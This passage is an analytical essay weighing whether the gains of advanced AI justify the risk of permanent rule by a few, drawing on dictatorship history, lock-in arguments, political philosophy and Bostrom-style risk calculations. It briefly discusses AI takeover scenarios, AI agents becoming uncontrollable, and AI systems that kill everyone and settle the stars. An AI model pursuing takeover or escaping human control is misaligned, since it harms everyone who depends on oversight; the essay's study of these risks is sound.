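These numbers are less consistent than they look because they describe different events. A coup in the United States might last ten years, and a group of 20 people could control the future without being totalitarian. The two recent forecasts are not independent either. Forethought employs Davidson and published nonplus's estimate, and Hadshar, who also works there, wrote the briefing for 80,000 Hours. People who spend their careers on a danger tend to be the ones who think it is large, but hardly anyone else has tried to estimate this one. A reasonable person could defend 3% or 40%, but it would be much harder to defend a figure low enough to justify ignoring the risk.

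### How dictatorships have ended

Dictators have usually lost power to people close to them. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), the political scientist Milan Svolik tallied the ways 303 authoritarian leaders lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share | Whom it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% | Officers and officials who changed sides |
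| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Crowds, and soldiers who would not stop them |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | People whose cooperation the leader needed |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Somebody who could get close enough |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | A stronger country |

The public often gains little when a dictator falls. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that collapsed after the Second World War gave way to another autocracy. But even where a bad successor took over, somebody had been able to remove the ruler.

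**Coups.** AI could have its largest effect on the risk of coups, because the usual threat to a dictator comes from the people he relies on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that he could do without a coalition of human supporters if AI systems that followed his commands ran the state. AI systems commanding the army would have no ambitions of their own unless somebody gave them some.

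The ruler would still depend on whoever builds and maintains the machines. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI makes a state stronger but makes its leader dependent on AI agents and their providers. An engineer who can change what the robots obey could threaten the ruler much as the commander of a palace guard could. The ruler could split the work between rival suppliers, as dictators have long split their armed forces, or could eventually have AI systems do the maintenance too. He would be most vulnerable during the changeover, when he had already alienated his generals but still needed engineers to run the machines.

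Twenty rulers would also be less secure than one. They could fall out, and each would have a reason to seize the machines before the others did. This might leave a single ruler, which would be no better for the public, but divisions among rulers have often given people outside the group a chance to challenge them.

**Revolt and public pressure.** Uprisings and strikes would lose most of their power under full automation, and cheaper surveillance could stop many protests before they began. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six AI systems already in use, including licence-plate readers, vans with live facial recognition and a predictive policing platform. It found that scattered systems can support authoritarian rule just as centralised ones can, and that they escape oversight because they are scattered. A government might therefore acquire most of the systems it needed to watch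 everyone without deciding to set up mass surveillance.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, by contrast, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because their AI agents will become impossible to control and their economies will produce more and more redundant and disaffected citizens. Uncontrollable agents would be a serious problem for a dictator, but that prediction holds only if alignment fails. Disaffected citizens are dangerous to a dictator mainly if machines replace workers before they replace soldiers and police.

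Machines guarding a ruler against assassination would not take bribes or hold grudges, but somebody might hack them. Killing him might also achieve less than it used to, if AI systems kept following his instructions.

**Defeat by another country.** Foreign intervention accounts for only 5% of the cases, but it removed some of the worst regimes, including the Khmer Rouge. A country far ahead in AI might be too strong for others to defeat, and under a world government there would be no other countries to intervene. Caplan thought that rivals mattered even when they did not invade, because people in a totalitarian state could see that life was better elsewhere, and some could leave. His estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of countries.

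**Economic failure.** Svolik's table doesn't list economic failure separately, because a bad economy removes a ruler indirectly, through unpaid soldiers, officials who lose faith or hungry crowds. Dictatorships have often run their economies badly, partly because people are afraid to tell the ruler the truth. AI might provide honest figures without the risk of plots. Davidson raises the possibility that a dictator could become as rich as a free economy allows, without granting freedom, by leaving ordinary business to markets and putting loyal AI systems in charge of the important decisions. He says he has not thought much about whether this would work. Even if it did not, a ruler with full automation could survive a great deal of waste, because the robots would not rebel if the money ran out.

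**Death and succession.** A dictator's death usually doesn't end the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. But the regime often behaves differently afterwards. Caplan's main examples were Stalin and Mao, whose successors kept the one-party state but gave up much of the terror. He feared that longer lives for rulers and better tests of their heirs' loyalty would prevent such changes. AI could prevent them more directly, since a government run by AI systems could, according to 80,000 Hours, preserve a dead ruler's values permanently.

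### Whether lock-in is possible

Making coups impossible would make a dictatorship last much longer, but not forever. Suppose a ruler has a 6% chance of losing power each year, divided between causes in the same proportions as in Svolik's table. If AI prevented every coup and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to about 2%, and the ruler would last fifty years on average instead of seventeen, if he lived that long. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a yearly risk below 0.07%. Lock-in therefore requires rulers to prevent nearly every cause of losing power at the same time, and to keep doing so.

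Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve an institution's goals for a very long time. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget, change their minds and interpret the founding documents to suit themselves. An institution staffed by AI systems could avoid most of this. It could store exact copies of a ruler's goals, or of a mind that understood them, in many places and repair any that became corrupted. If it was unclear what the ruler would have wanted in a new situation, the institution could restart an original copy of that mind and ask it. It could also have AI systems check each other for signs of drift.

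Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the world's main powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their conclusion assumes that AI alignment has been solved and that the institution has no serious rival, and it doesn't cover how likely anyone is to try to create one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests ways in which power could become permanent, including a single world government and AI systems whose loyalty never changes.

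One objection is that exact copying also preserves mistakes. A ruler who writes down goals in 2040 cannot anticipate what the world will be like in 2400, and AI systems that faithfully follow the old instructions might do something the ruler would have hated. Finnveden and colleagues have a fairly good answer, which is to store the ruler's mind so that it can be consulted later. But a ruler who wakes up in 2400 and learns what has happened since might not agree with their former self. An institution could avoid this by never letting the ruler learn anything new, but it would then be governed by somebody who understood the world less and less.

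Another objection is that many people in history wrongly thought their arrangements would last for ever. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions. But all those arrangements depended on people in every generation who could stop obeying, and the argument for lock-in is that rule through advanced AI would not. History is therefore better evidence about the early years, when the rulers would still need people.

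AI would let rulers make their power permanent, but they would also have to want to. A group that controlled everything could instead restore elections or divide up the machines, and it would have no enemies to fear while it did so. How long its rule lasted would therefore depend a great deal on what kind of people the rulers were.

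## Whether people could live well under rulers they cannot remove

Rulers who cannot be removed could still choose to be kind, and advanced AI would let them help people while giving up very little. Someone who supports accepting the risk can therefore agree that rule by a small group is fairly likely but deny that it would be a disaster for the people who now have the worst lives. A woman in forced labour at a brick kiln, for example, already has a master. She lacks money and the right to leave, and a generous ruler could give her both.

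### What generosity would cost

Suppose the rulers paid everyone on Earth 10,000 dollars a year. World Report Now's *GDP, current US$* gives a world population of 8.2 billion, so this would cost 82 trillion dollars a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts world output in 2026 at slightly over 128 trillion dollars. The payments would therefore take 64% of current world output, which is unworkable. If output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, they would take less than 1%.

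A dollar also buys more in poor countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts this year's world output at 222.8 trillion dollars after adjusting for these price differences. The last column of the table uses that measure.

| World output | Share needed to pay everyone 10,000 dollars | Share needed to give everyone what 10,000 dollars buys in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2026 | 64% | 37% |
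| Ten times as large | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| A hundred times as large | 0.64% | 0.37% |

By present standards, the payment would be a very good deal for the poor. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people live on less than 3 dollars a day, or about 1,100 dollars a year. The payment would raise their incomes roughly ninefold, to 50,000 dollars a year for a family of five.

But the sums depend on fast growth. At the 2.6% rate the IMF forecasts for 2026, output would take about 90 years to grow tenfold. At 30% a year, it would take less than nine years to grow tenfold and less than eighteen to grow a hundredfold. The payment might also buy less than it seems to if the rulers' machines used enough land and electricity to make both expensive.

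Rulers who could easily afford the payment might still not make it. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, which is close to the hundredfold figure in the table. Most of them have never met it, even though most are democracies whose voters mean well. Rose Hadshar said in her interview with 80,000 Hours that rich countries let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would be financially trivial.

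### Why secure rulers might be gentle

Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power. 80,000 Hours points out that autocrats whom nobody could overthrow would have no rational reason to censor newspapers or torture dissidents, though spite and fanaticism would remain. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) makes a similar point about callous people, who often behave badly because it gets them something. Someone who already ran the world, with machines to supply every want, would have much less to gain by mistreating anybody. The profit motive for mistreatment would weaken too, as it did for landowners in the American South once machines picked the cotton.

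Fear and greed lie behind much of the cruelty in history, and secure rule with full automation would reduce both. This is a better argument than a simple appeal to the rulers' good nature. A single world power would also have no other great power to fight, although 80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to become that power could be very dangerous.

Rulers who cannot be removed may still treat people brutally if they do not feel safe. Stalin had no serious rival left in the Soviet Union by 1937, yet his police shot nearly 700,000 people in that year and the next. A ruler whose AI systems could report every hostile remark in the country might feel safer than Stalin did, or might feel more threatened after hearing so many more of them.

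Rulers may gain nothing by helping people, even if they also gain nothing by hurting them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a basic income. In what he presents as an unlikely worst case, they might retreat into isolated palaces and eventually see no reason for the masses to exist. He is right about the incentive, but people often spend small amounts of money without one, as when they give to animal charities. If a decent income for everybody cost 0.64% of output, a mild fondness for humanity would be enough for rulers to pay for it, though the public would have nothing else to rely on.

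### Who would be in charge

Whether the rulers had even that much goodwill would depend partly on how they got power. In a note it labels as rough, Forethought expects people who seize power to be unusually high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. It leans towards the view that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a human, partly because humans are more prone to sadism and revenge. The claim about character is an argument from plausibility, but a simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. If 5% of the people with a chance to seize power are callous, and callous people are twenty times as likely as others to take the chance, about half of those who take it will be callous.

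Nobody knows whether twenty is the right number. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders. But most of that research covers ordinary organisations, where a ruthless person has to get past colleagues and a personnel department. A coup presumably selects more strongly for those traits. Somebody who won a technological race and then found that nobody could stop him might be fairly normal. 80,000 Hours considers a ruler who takes power reluctantly, because rivals were racing to build unsafe AI, but does not think this likely.

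Power may corrupt people who were normal when they gained it. In experiments published by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues in 2015, some players acted as leaders and divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose options that made the group poorer and themselves richer. Those with more followers, or with more such options, abused their position more. Leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Other experiments, by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), suggest that power makes people more selfish if morality matters little to how they see themselves, and less selfish if it matters a lot. Both sets of experiments involved small stakes and short periods. Holding power for decades, surrounded by assistants designed to please, would test a ruler's character much more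 severely.

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled two countries at once, with different limits on his power. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave all men the vote. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he answered to nobody. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to make villagers collect rubber, and millions probably died. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used the contrast to argue that institutions matter more than a ruler's character. Racism must also explain some of the difference. And Leopold's agents terrorised villagers because he needed people to collect the rubber, so his example is stronger evidence about unchecked power in general than about unchecked power with robots.

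### Citizens and workers in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are the nearest thing to a working model of the hopeful case. Ruling families in Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates share oil and gas money with citizens who have little or no say in government. Citizens get free healthcare and schooling, help with housing and often an undemanding state job, and they pay no income tax on their wages. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, the Emirates ranked above both Britain and the United States. (People in a country that jails its critics may be careful with interviewers, but the comfort is real.)

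Rulers whom citizens cannot remove can withdraw the benefits they provide. After the price of oil fell in 2020, the Saudi government tripled its sales tax and stopped a cost-of-living allowance, and no citizen could vote against either decision. Kuwait has been less autocratic than its neighbours, but in 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, which entitles people to most of the benefits. Many of them were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage.

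Like the sultan of Oman, these rulers have had to worry about revolt. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about 3,600 dollars) and more than a year of free basic food, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. The Saudi king soon announced about 130 billion dollars of extra spending. The Gulf states are evidence that people without a vote can live comfortably, but their rulers might not pay for this if revolt were impossible.

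Most workers in Qatar and the Emirates are not citizens, and about nine residents in ten are foreigners. Under the sponsorship system, called *kafala*, migrant workers have depended on their employers for their legal right to stay. They have often arrived in debt to a recruiter, and many employers have kept their passports even where the law forbids it. Until recently they usually needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatar, under heavy foreign criticism before it hosted the 2022 World Cup, dropped that requirement and set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about 275 dollars, plus food and housing. Many migrants still choose to come because the work is better than their alternatives at home.

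The citizens of these countries live roughly as optimists expect everyone to live under rulers with advanced AI. The migrant workers do not, which shows how much depends on whom the rulers choose to support. If robots replaced a builder from Nepal, he would be free of his sponsor, but he would be sent home without a wage. An optimist can fairly reply that no emir could afford to support all of Nepal and Bangladesh, whereas rulers with advanced AI could. But those rulers would have to want to support people who had never been their subjects and could do nothing for them.

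### The kindly master

In June 2018 Saudi Arabia allowed women to drive. A few weeks earlier, the police had arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. The government was prepared to give women this freedom but not to let them demand it, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has a theory of what is wrong with that. He belongs to a tradition called republicanism, which has nothing to do with the American party and goes back to ancient Rome. As he explained to Persuasion, the Romans thought that what made people unfree was having a boss. His argument, applied to rule by a few, goes like this:

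1. A person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in her life.
2. A slave whose kindly master leaves her alone is still subject to that power, so she is not free.
3. People whose rulers nobody can check or remove are in the same position as this slave.
4. Therefore they are not free, however well their rulers treat them.

The rival view is that freedom just means being left alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes some odd results of that view. A slave would become freer as she learned to read her master's moods and keep him happy. A colony that its empire mostly ignored would become less free after independence if its new government passed more laws than the empire had. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley thought that the lightly taxed American colonists were in servitude, because a parliament that could take one penny from them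 could also take their last. A universal income would raise a similar worry if the rulers could stop paying it.

Pettit's entry *Republicanism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2003) adds that dependence affects how people behave even if nobody ever harms them. They watch for the whims of the powerful and become servile when they need to. Someone who lived on a ruler's payments might well hesitate to complain about him.

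Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that the second premise shows only that the slave's comfort is insecure. They argue that if she could be certain her master would never interfere, she would have nothing left to complain about. Pettit replies that she could be made safe either by finding her a kinder master or by reducing her master's power over her, but that only the second would make her free.

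Advanced AI could give this dispute practical importance. Rulers might order their machines to pay everyone forever and to refuse any later order to stop, which would make the income about as secure as anything can be. Some republicans, who think power is acceptable if known and reliable rules control it, could accept this arrangement, at least for the payments. Others, including Pettit, think the people affected must control the power themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob does not dominate her, because she set the terms. The people receiving the income would not have set the terms for their rulers. But rulers who bound themselves in this way would have given up some of their power, and if they did the same with policing and the courts, the result would be somewhat like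 a constitution.

Republican theorists also face the objection that children are under their parents' power and are usually better off for it. One answer is that children outgrow that power, which subjects under lock-in never would.

The example of the kindly master does not establish how bad it is to be unfree, which matters a great deal for the kiln worker. Pettit counts employers, husbands and local bullies as masters as well as kings, and domination comes in degrees. The kiln worker would exchange an owner who controls where she sleeps for a distant ruler who sends her money. She might be less dominated as a result, even by Pettit's standards, particularly if her present government already ignores her. A nurse in Denmark would give up far more. The example therefore gives people who are already fairly free a good reason to reject the bargain, but gives people in bondage a much weaker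 one.

### Liberty, wealth and bread

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that no amount of money could justify taking away basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and the right to take part in politics, in a society able to secure them. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) gives these liberties "absolute weight" against the public good and allows one to be limited only for the sake of another. On his view, a government may not deny a group the vote on the grounds that the group might block policies needed for growth, even if the people who lose the vote are the ones who get the money.

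In his original argument, Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He argues that as a society gets richer, extra wealth does less for people, while their liberties matter more because they are better able to use them. Beyond some point it becomes irrational to give up liberty for wealth, so people choosing this way would put liberty first.

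The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that self-interest alone could justify Rawls's priority of liberty, according to course notes from Pomona College. If a society bans trading political liberty for money, the worst-off person is someone poor who would gladly make the trade. If it allows the trade, the worst-off person is someone who badly wants the lost liberties and cares nothing for the money. Self-interest alone does not show which of them is worse off. Hart suspected that Rawls was relying on the ideal of a public-spirited citizen who regards politics as one of the chief goods of life, according to further notes from the college. Rawls largely accepted this, and his 1981 lecture bases the priority of liberty on a liberal ideal of citizens as free and equal, rather than on rational interests alone. Workers who sew shirts for fourteen hours a day may never have had time to find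 out whether they share this ideal.

Rawls did make an exception for countries like hers. He gave liberty priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning that a society could establish these liberties and its people could use them if the political will existed. The wealth this requires "need not be especially high", so the exception covers only quite desperate places. It would also be a weak justification for rule by a few. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls let a poor society restrict liberty only to reach the point where everyone could enjoy it, and lock-in would mean never reaching that point. Full automation would also make the society rich, so the exception would no longer apply. One of his rules, reproduced in a Pomona College (2015) handout, adds that unequal liberty must be acceptable to the people who have less of it.

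Bhargava's *Poverty and political freedom* describes the common-sense view that freedom means little to people without food, clothing or shelter. On this view, a government that feeds everyone is better than one that respects their rights but cannot feed them. The economist Amartya Sen replied that poor people need rights partly in order to get food. He could find no substantial famine in any independent democracy with a fairly free press. India's last big famine was in 1943, under British rule, and it has had none since it became a democracy, though it remained very poor. China was doing better economically than India in many ways, but nearly 30 million people died in its famine of 1958 to 1961. The government kept its disastrous policies in place for three years, with no opposition party or free newspaper to attack them. Sen also found no convincing evidence that economies generally grow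 faster under dictatorships, despite the success of a few like Singapore.

Sen argued that free newspapers inform a government that people are hungry, and elections give it a reason to care. AI systems could supply the information at least as well, so a well-meaning ruler would be much less likely to cause a famine by mistake, but they would not give a ruler a reason to care. Famine would also be less likely in a very rich world, where a ruler could prevent hunger at almost no cost. But Sen argued that undemocratic governments let famines happen even though they were already cheap to prevent.

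He also thought that people work out what they need partly by arguing about it in public. This makes even a prosperous dictatorship worse than it looks. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that an "enlightened welfare state" run by a few people would still be much less good than a future in which everyone had proper representation. The Romans had good roads and plenty of public bread but thought slavery was normal, and 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that their moral blind spots had become permanent policy.

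The most famous defender of the opposite view is the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). In a story told by one of the brothers, Christ returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition, and the Inquisitor, an old cardinal, has him arrested. Christ had refused the devil's suggestion to turn stones into bread because he wanted people to follow him freely, and the Inquisitor reproaches him for this. He says that most people find freedom a torment and will hand it to anyone who feeds them and tells them what to believe. He concludes that a few rulers should take on the misery of choosing so that everyone else can be as happy as children.

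The Inquisitor's argument depends on a claim about economics and a claim about human nature. He says that "freedom and bread enough for all are inconceivable together", because people will never manage to share. Advanced AI could produce far more than enough bread, so sharing would require less sacrifice and the excuse for taking people's freedom would be weaker. The claim about human nature has some plausibility, since many people find politics tiresome and would happily leave it to somebody else. But in a democracy, those people can take an interest again when things go wrong. The Inquisitor also lies to his subjects about what he believes, which suggests he doubts they would agree to the arrangement if they understood it.

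### Rulers who promised to free the workers

In the twentieth century, Communist parties took power over a large part of the world with the declared aim of ending exploitation. Marx's followers had wanted workers to take over the state, and the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin predicted in *Statism and Anarchy* (1873) that workers who became rulers would stop being workers and start looking down on ordinary workers. Marx wrote in his notes on the book that a manufacturer does not stop being a capitalist when he becomes a town councillor, but his example was an official whom voters can remove at the next election.

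Lenin argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unions, so a disciplined party of professional revolutionaries had to lead them. In *The State and Revolution* (written in 1917), he promised that people would elect all officials, could dismiss them at any time and would pay them no more than a worker's wage. In January 1918 his government shut down the Constituent Assembly, after an election in which his party had won about a quarter of the vote. Three years later the government crushed the sailors of Kronstadt, who had demanded free elections to the workers' councils.

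Under Soviet rule, millions of peasants' children learned to read, healthcare was free, and unemployment largely disappeared. But the party set wages, ran the unions and suppressed strikes. From 1940 to 1956 it was a crime to leave a job without permission. About 18 million people passed through Stalin's forced-labour camps and colonies. In 1962, when workers in Novocherkassk went on strike over food prices and pay, troops opened fire and killed more than twenty people.

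Milovan Djilas helped lead communist Yugoslavia before he turned against the system. In *The New Class* (1957), he argued that party officials had become a ruling class. They formally owned almost nothing, but they decided who used the factories and who received the proceeds, which is most of what ownership means. Djilas was already in prison when the book came out, and the government added years to his sentence for it. His argument is a serious problem for Wilde's hope that machines could become "the property of all", because Soviet factories legally belonged to the whole people, yet this gave workers no way to dismiss their managers.

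The same danger would arise if a company or a government offered to control advanced AI on everyone's behalf and promised to hand over power when it was safe. People could not enforce that promise once they could no longer remove whoever made it. Soviet leaders also described their dictatorship as temporary, and many of them probably believed it.

The Soviet example is good evidence that new rulers will keep their power, but poor evidence that they will go on exploiting workers who are no longer useful. Stalin wanted steel, canals and gold, and could get them quickly only by driving people very hard, whereas a ruler with robots could get them without using prisoners.

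The Novocherkassk strike also shows that even badly treated workers had some leverage. For decades afterwards, the Soviet government avoided raising the price of staple foods, at great expense, because it feared more strikes. Rulers with full automation would face no strikes, so they would have no reason to shoot workers for striking, but also no reason to keep them happy.

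## How to weigh a gain now against a loss that may be permanent

Even someone who knew exactly how unremovable rulers would treat people would have to decide whether to risk living under them. The fourth premise of the six-step argument is that the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Testing it requires a probability, a value for each outcome and, most importantly, a decision about how far into the future to count.

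### Bostrom's operation

The closest published calculation is by Bostrom, who compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery. The disease to be treated is ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day. Each person's risk of dying on a given day is small, but it adds up over time. Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only people who are alive now.

The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which means living for about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy as long as

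(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

Life might also get better. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly risk of death before and after. Launching then gives people more on average if

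*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

With 20 extra years and a life twice as good, the threshold rises from 33% to 67%. With a life ten times as good, it is 93%.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances, the delay that gives people the most years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

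and if this comes out below zero, it is best to launch at once. When research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress usually shortens it too, because people die while little improves. The wait gets long when the risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (The table in Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years here, which seems to be a slip.)

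Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore advises building the system quickly, then pausing briefly before releasing it. He adds that his models alone do not support any particular policy.

The paper comes closest to the argument about exploitation when it discusses the worst off. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a good one, so they should generally want a launch sooner than comfortable people do. Many governments and philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, and Bostrom points out that anyone who accepts this has a reason to launch earlier.

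### When the danger is subjection

In Bostrom's analogy, a failed operation kills the patient. Under rule by a small group, the patient survives, and his life could be better or worse than before. The model therefore needs a separate value for that life.

Let a year of free abundance be worth *f*, a year under rule by a few *s*, and a year of a person's present life *w*. On this scale 1 is a year of free abundance and 0 is a year no better than being dead, so a negative number means a life worse than death. If *p* is the chance that going ahead leads to rule by a few, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*f* + *ps* a year on average, and staying as we are is worth *w*. The two are equal when

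*p* = (*f* − *w*) / (*f* − *s*)

Going ahead is the better bet below this break-even probability. The formula applies when *s* is lower than *w*. If life under the rulers would be at least as good as a person's present life, going ahead is the better bet at any probability, because even the bad outcome would leave that person no worse off. When *s* is 0, the formula is the same as Bostrom's with no gain in life expectancy.

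The table gives the break-even probability for an exploited worker whose present life is worth 0.2 and a comfortable person whose life is worth 0.6. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Life under the rulers | Exploited worker (*w* = 0.2) | Comfortable person (*w* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Well fed but powerless (*s* = 0.5) | Any probability | 80% |
| No better than being dead (*s* = 0) | 80% | 40% |
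| Much worse than death (*s* = −1) | 40% | 20% |

At nonplus's estimate of about 23%, only the comfortable person who expects very cruel rulers would refuse. This supports going ahead more strongly than many opponents would expect. It also shows how two sensible people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the decision.

But the calculation favours going ahead too much, because it assumes that everybody gets free abundance unless a few people seize power. The garment worker might instead lose her job to a robot in a country that cannot tax the robot's owner. Suppose that being excluded in this way leaves her with a life worth 0.1, and that the chance of rule by a few is 23%. She should then go ahead only if the chance of exclusion is below 63%, or below 38% if the rulers would be very cruel. If her country exports little besides cheap labour, the chance could be higher than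 either limit.

Present conditions may also change if we refuse. Ordinary growth and better laws may raise *w*, which lowers the break-even probability. But somebody else may build the machines. If refusing still left a 20% chance of rule by a few, with *s* at 0, it would be worth an average of only 0.48 a year to the comfortable person, and the break-even probability would rise from 40% to 52%.

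The comfortable person's answer also depends on how much good extra wealth does. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the economist Charles Jones modelled the trade-off between explosive growth from AI and the risk of extinction. He found that growth is worth the risk only if people gain a lot of life expectancy or if their utility is close to logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to well-being. If extra wealth adds less than that, a comfortable person's life may already be worth 0.9, and with *s* at 0 the break-even probability is only 10%. The kiln worker's position is different because most of her gain would come from rest, safety and the right to leave.

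Priority for the worst off can also weigh against going ahead, because rule by a few could create a great many badly off people. Bostrom applies it to people who are badly off now, which favours going ahead, but someone who gives extra weight to bad lives should presumably give it to both groups. One way to do this is to replace each value in the formula with its square root, which makes gains at the bottom count for more. With *s* at 0, this lowers the exploited worker's break-even probability from 80% to 55% and the comfortable person's from 40% to 23%.

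If both outcomes last 1,400 years, as with Bostrom's long lives, and refusing gives people 40 more years of their present lives, the highest risk that both the worker and the comfortable person should accept is about 98% or more when *s* is 0, and about 50% when *s* is −1. Their present lives hardly affect the answer, because 40 years is so little compared with 1,400. Long life therefore strengthens the case for going ahead for both, even if the rulers would treat people terribly.

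### What a year's wait is worth

People could also go ahead later, after making rule by a few less likely. Take the exploited worker again, with *f* at 1, *s* at 0, *w* at 0.2 and a 20% risk. If *T* years are at stake, going ahead now is worth *T*(1 − *p*) on average. If she waits a year and this cuts the risk by *d*, she gets one more year of her present life and then *T* − 1 years at the lower risk. Waiting is better if

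*d* > (1 − *p* − *w*) / (*T* − 1)

The table shows how large the cut has to be. The last column gives the wait that is best for the exploited worker, assuming that precautions remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Years at stake | Cut needed, exploited worker | Cut needed, comfortable person | Worker's best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 percentage points | 2.2 points | None |
| 40 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 2 years |
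| 1,000 | 0.06 points | 0.02 points | 31 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006 points | 0.00002 points | 97 years |

How long to wait for the gain depends on how far into the future one looks. A woman who considers only the rest of her own life should wait a couple of years at most. Someone who counts a million years of future people should ask her to wait for the rest of her life and her children to wait for most of theirs, which is a lot to ask of people in forced labour.

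A long future makes waiting worthwhile only if the loss would also last a long time. If the rulers would fall after *L* years and free abundance would follow, waiting has to cut the risk by more than (1 − *w*)/*L*. For a regime that lasts 50 years, this is 1.6 percentage points, however many centuries come afterwards. So a person who doubts that lock-in is possible can care a great deal about future generations and still not want to wait.

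Discounting the future has a similar effect. At 3% a year, a common rate in economics, a permanent loss counts for about as much as an undiscounted loss lasting 34 years, and the exploited worker needs a cut of 1.8 points before she should wait. In Bostrom's basic model, discounting lengthens the wait because most of the gain is extra centuries of life in the distant future. He notes that it can shorten the wait when life after the launch would be much better than life now, as it would be for an exploited worker.

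### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's own earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) contains the most famous argument for waiting. He estimated that the stars of our galactic neighbourhood could support at least 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, so each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed, because a catastrophe could lose everything, while any delay we could cause is tiny compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. Cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

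That conclusion follows if possible future people count as much as living ones. Bostrom said in the same essay that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed. He worked out what this balance might look like in a 2026 paper. So the two papers do not contradict each other, although they give almost opposite practical advice.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would not delay it by a decade to cut the risk by one point. We can roughly check this position by counting only people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would allow at most 62 million deaths, assuming that AI would have prevented all of them. In a world of 8.2 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected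 deaths. The one-year delay would therefore prevent 820 million expected deaths and allow at most 62 million, while the ten-year delay would prevent 82 million and allow up to 620 million. (Barnett estimates that a decade's delay would allow nearly a billion deaths, which seems too high.) A delay breaks even if it reduces extinction risk by about three quarters of a percentage point per year.

Barnett gives two reasons for ignoring the 10<sup>23</sup> figure. The first is that AI systems that killed everybody would presumably carry on and might settle the stars themselves, whereas an asteroid that killed everybody would leave a dead planet. Extinction caused by AI would therefore be a disaster for eight billion people, but not an astronomical one. The second reason is that nobody can predict the far future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so Barnett thinks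 it absurd to impose large burdens on living people for the sake of effects over billions of years.

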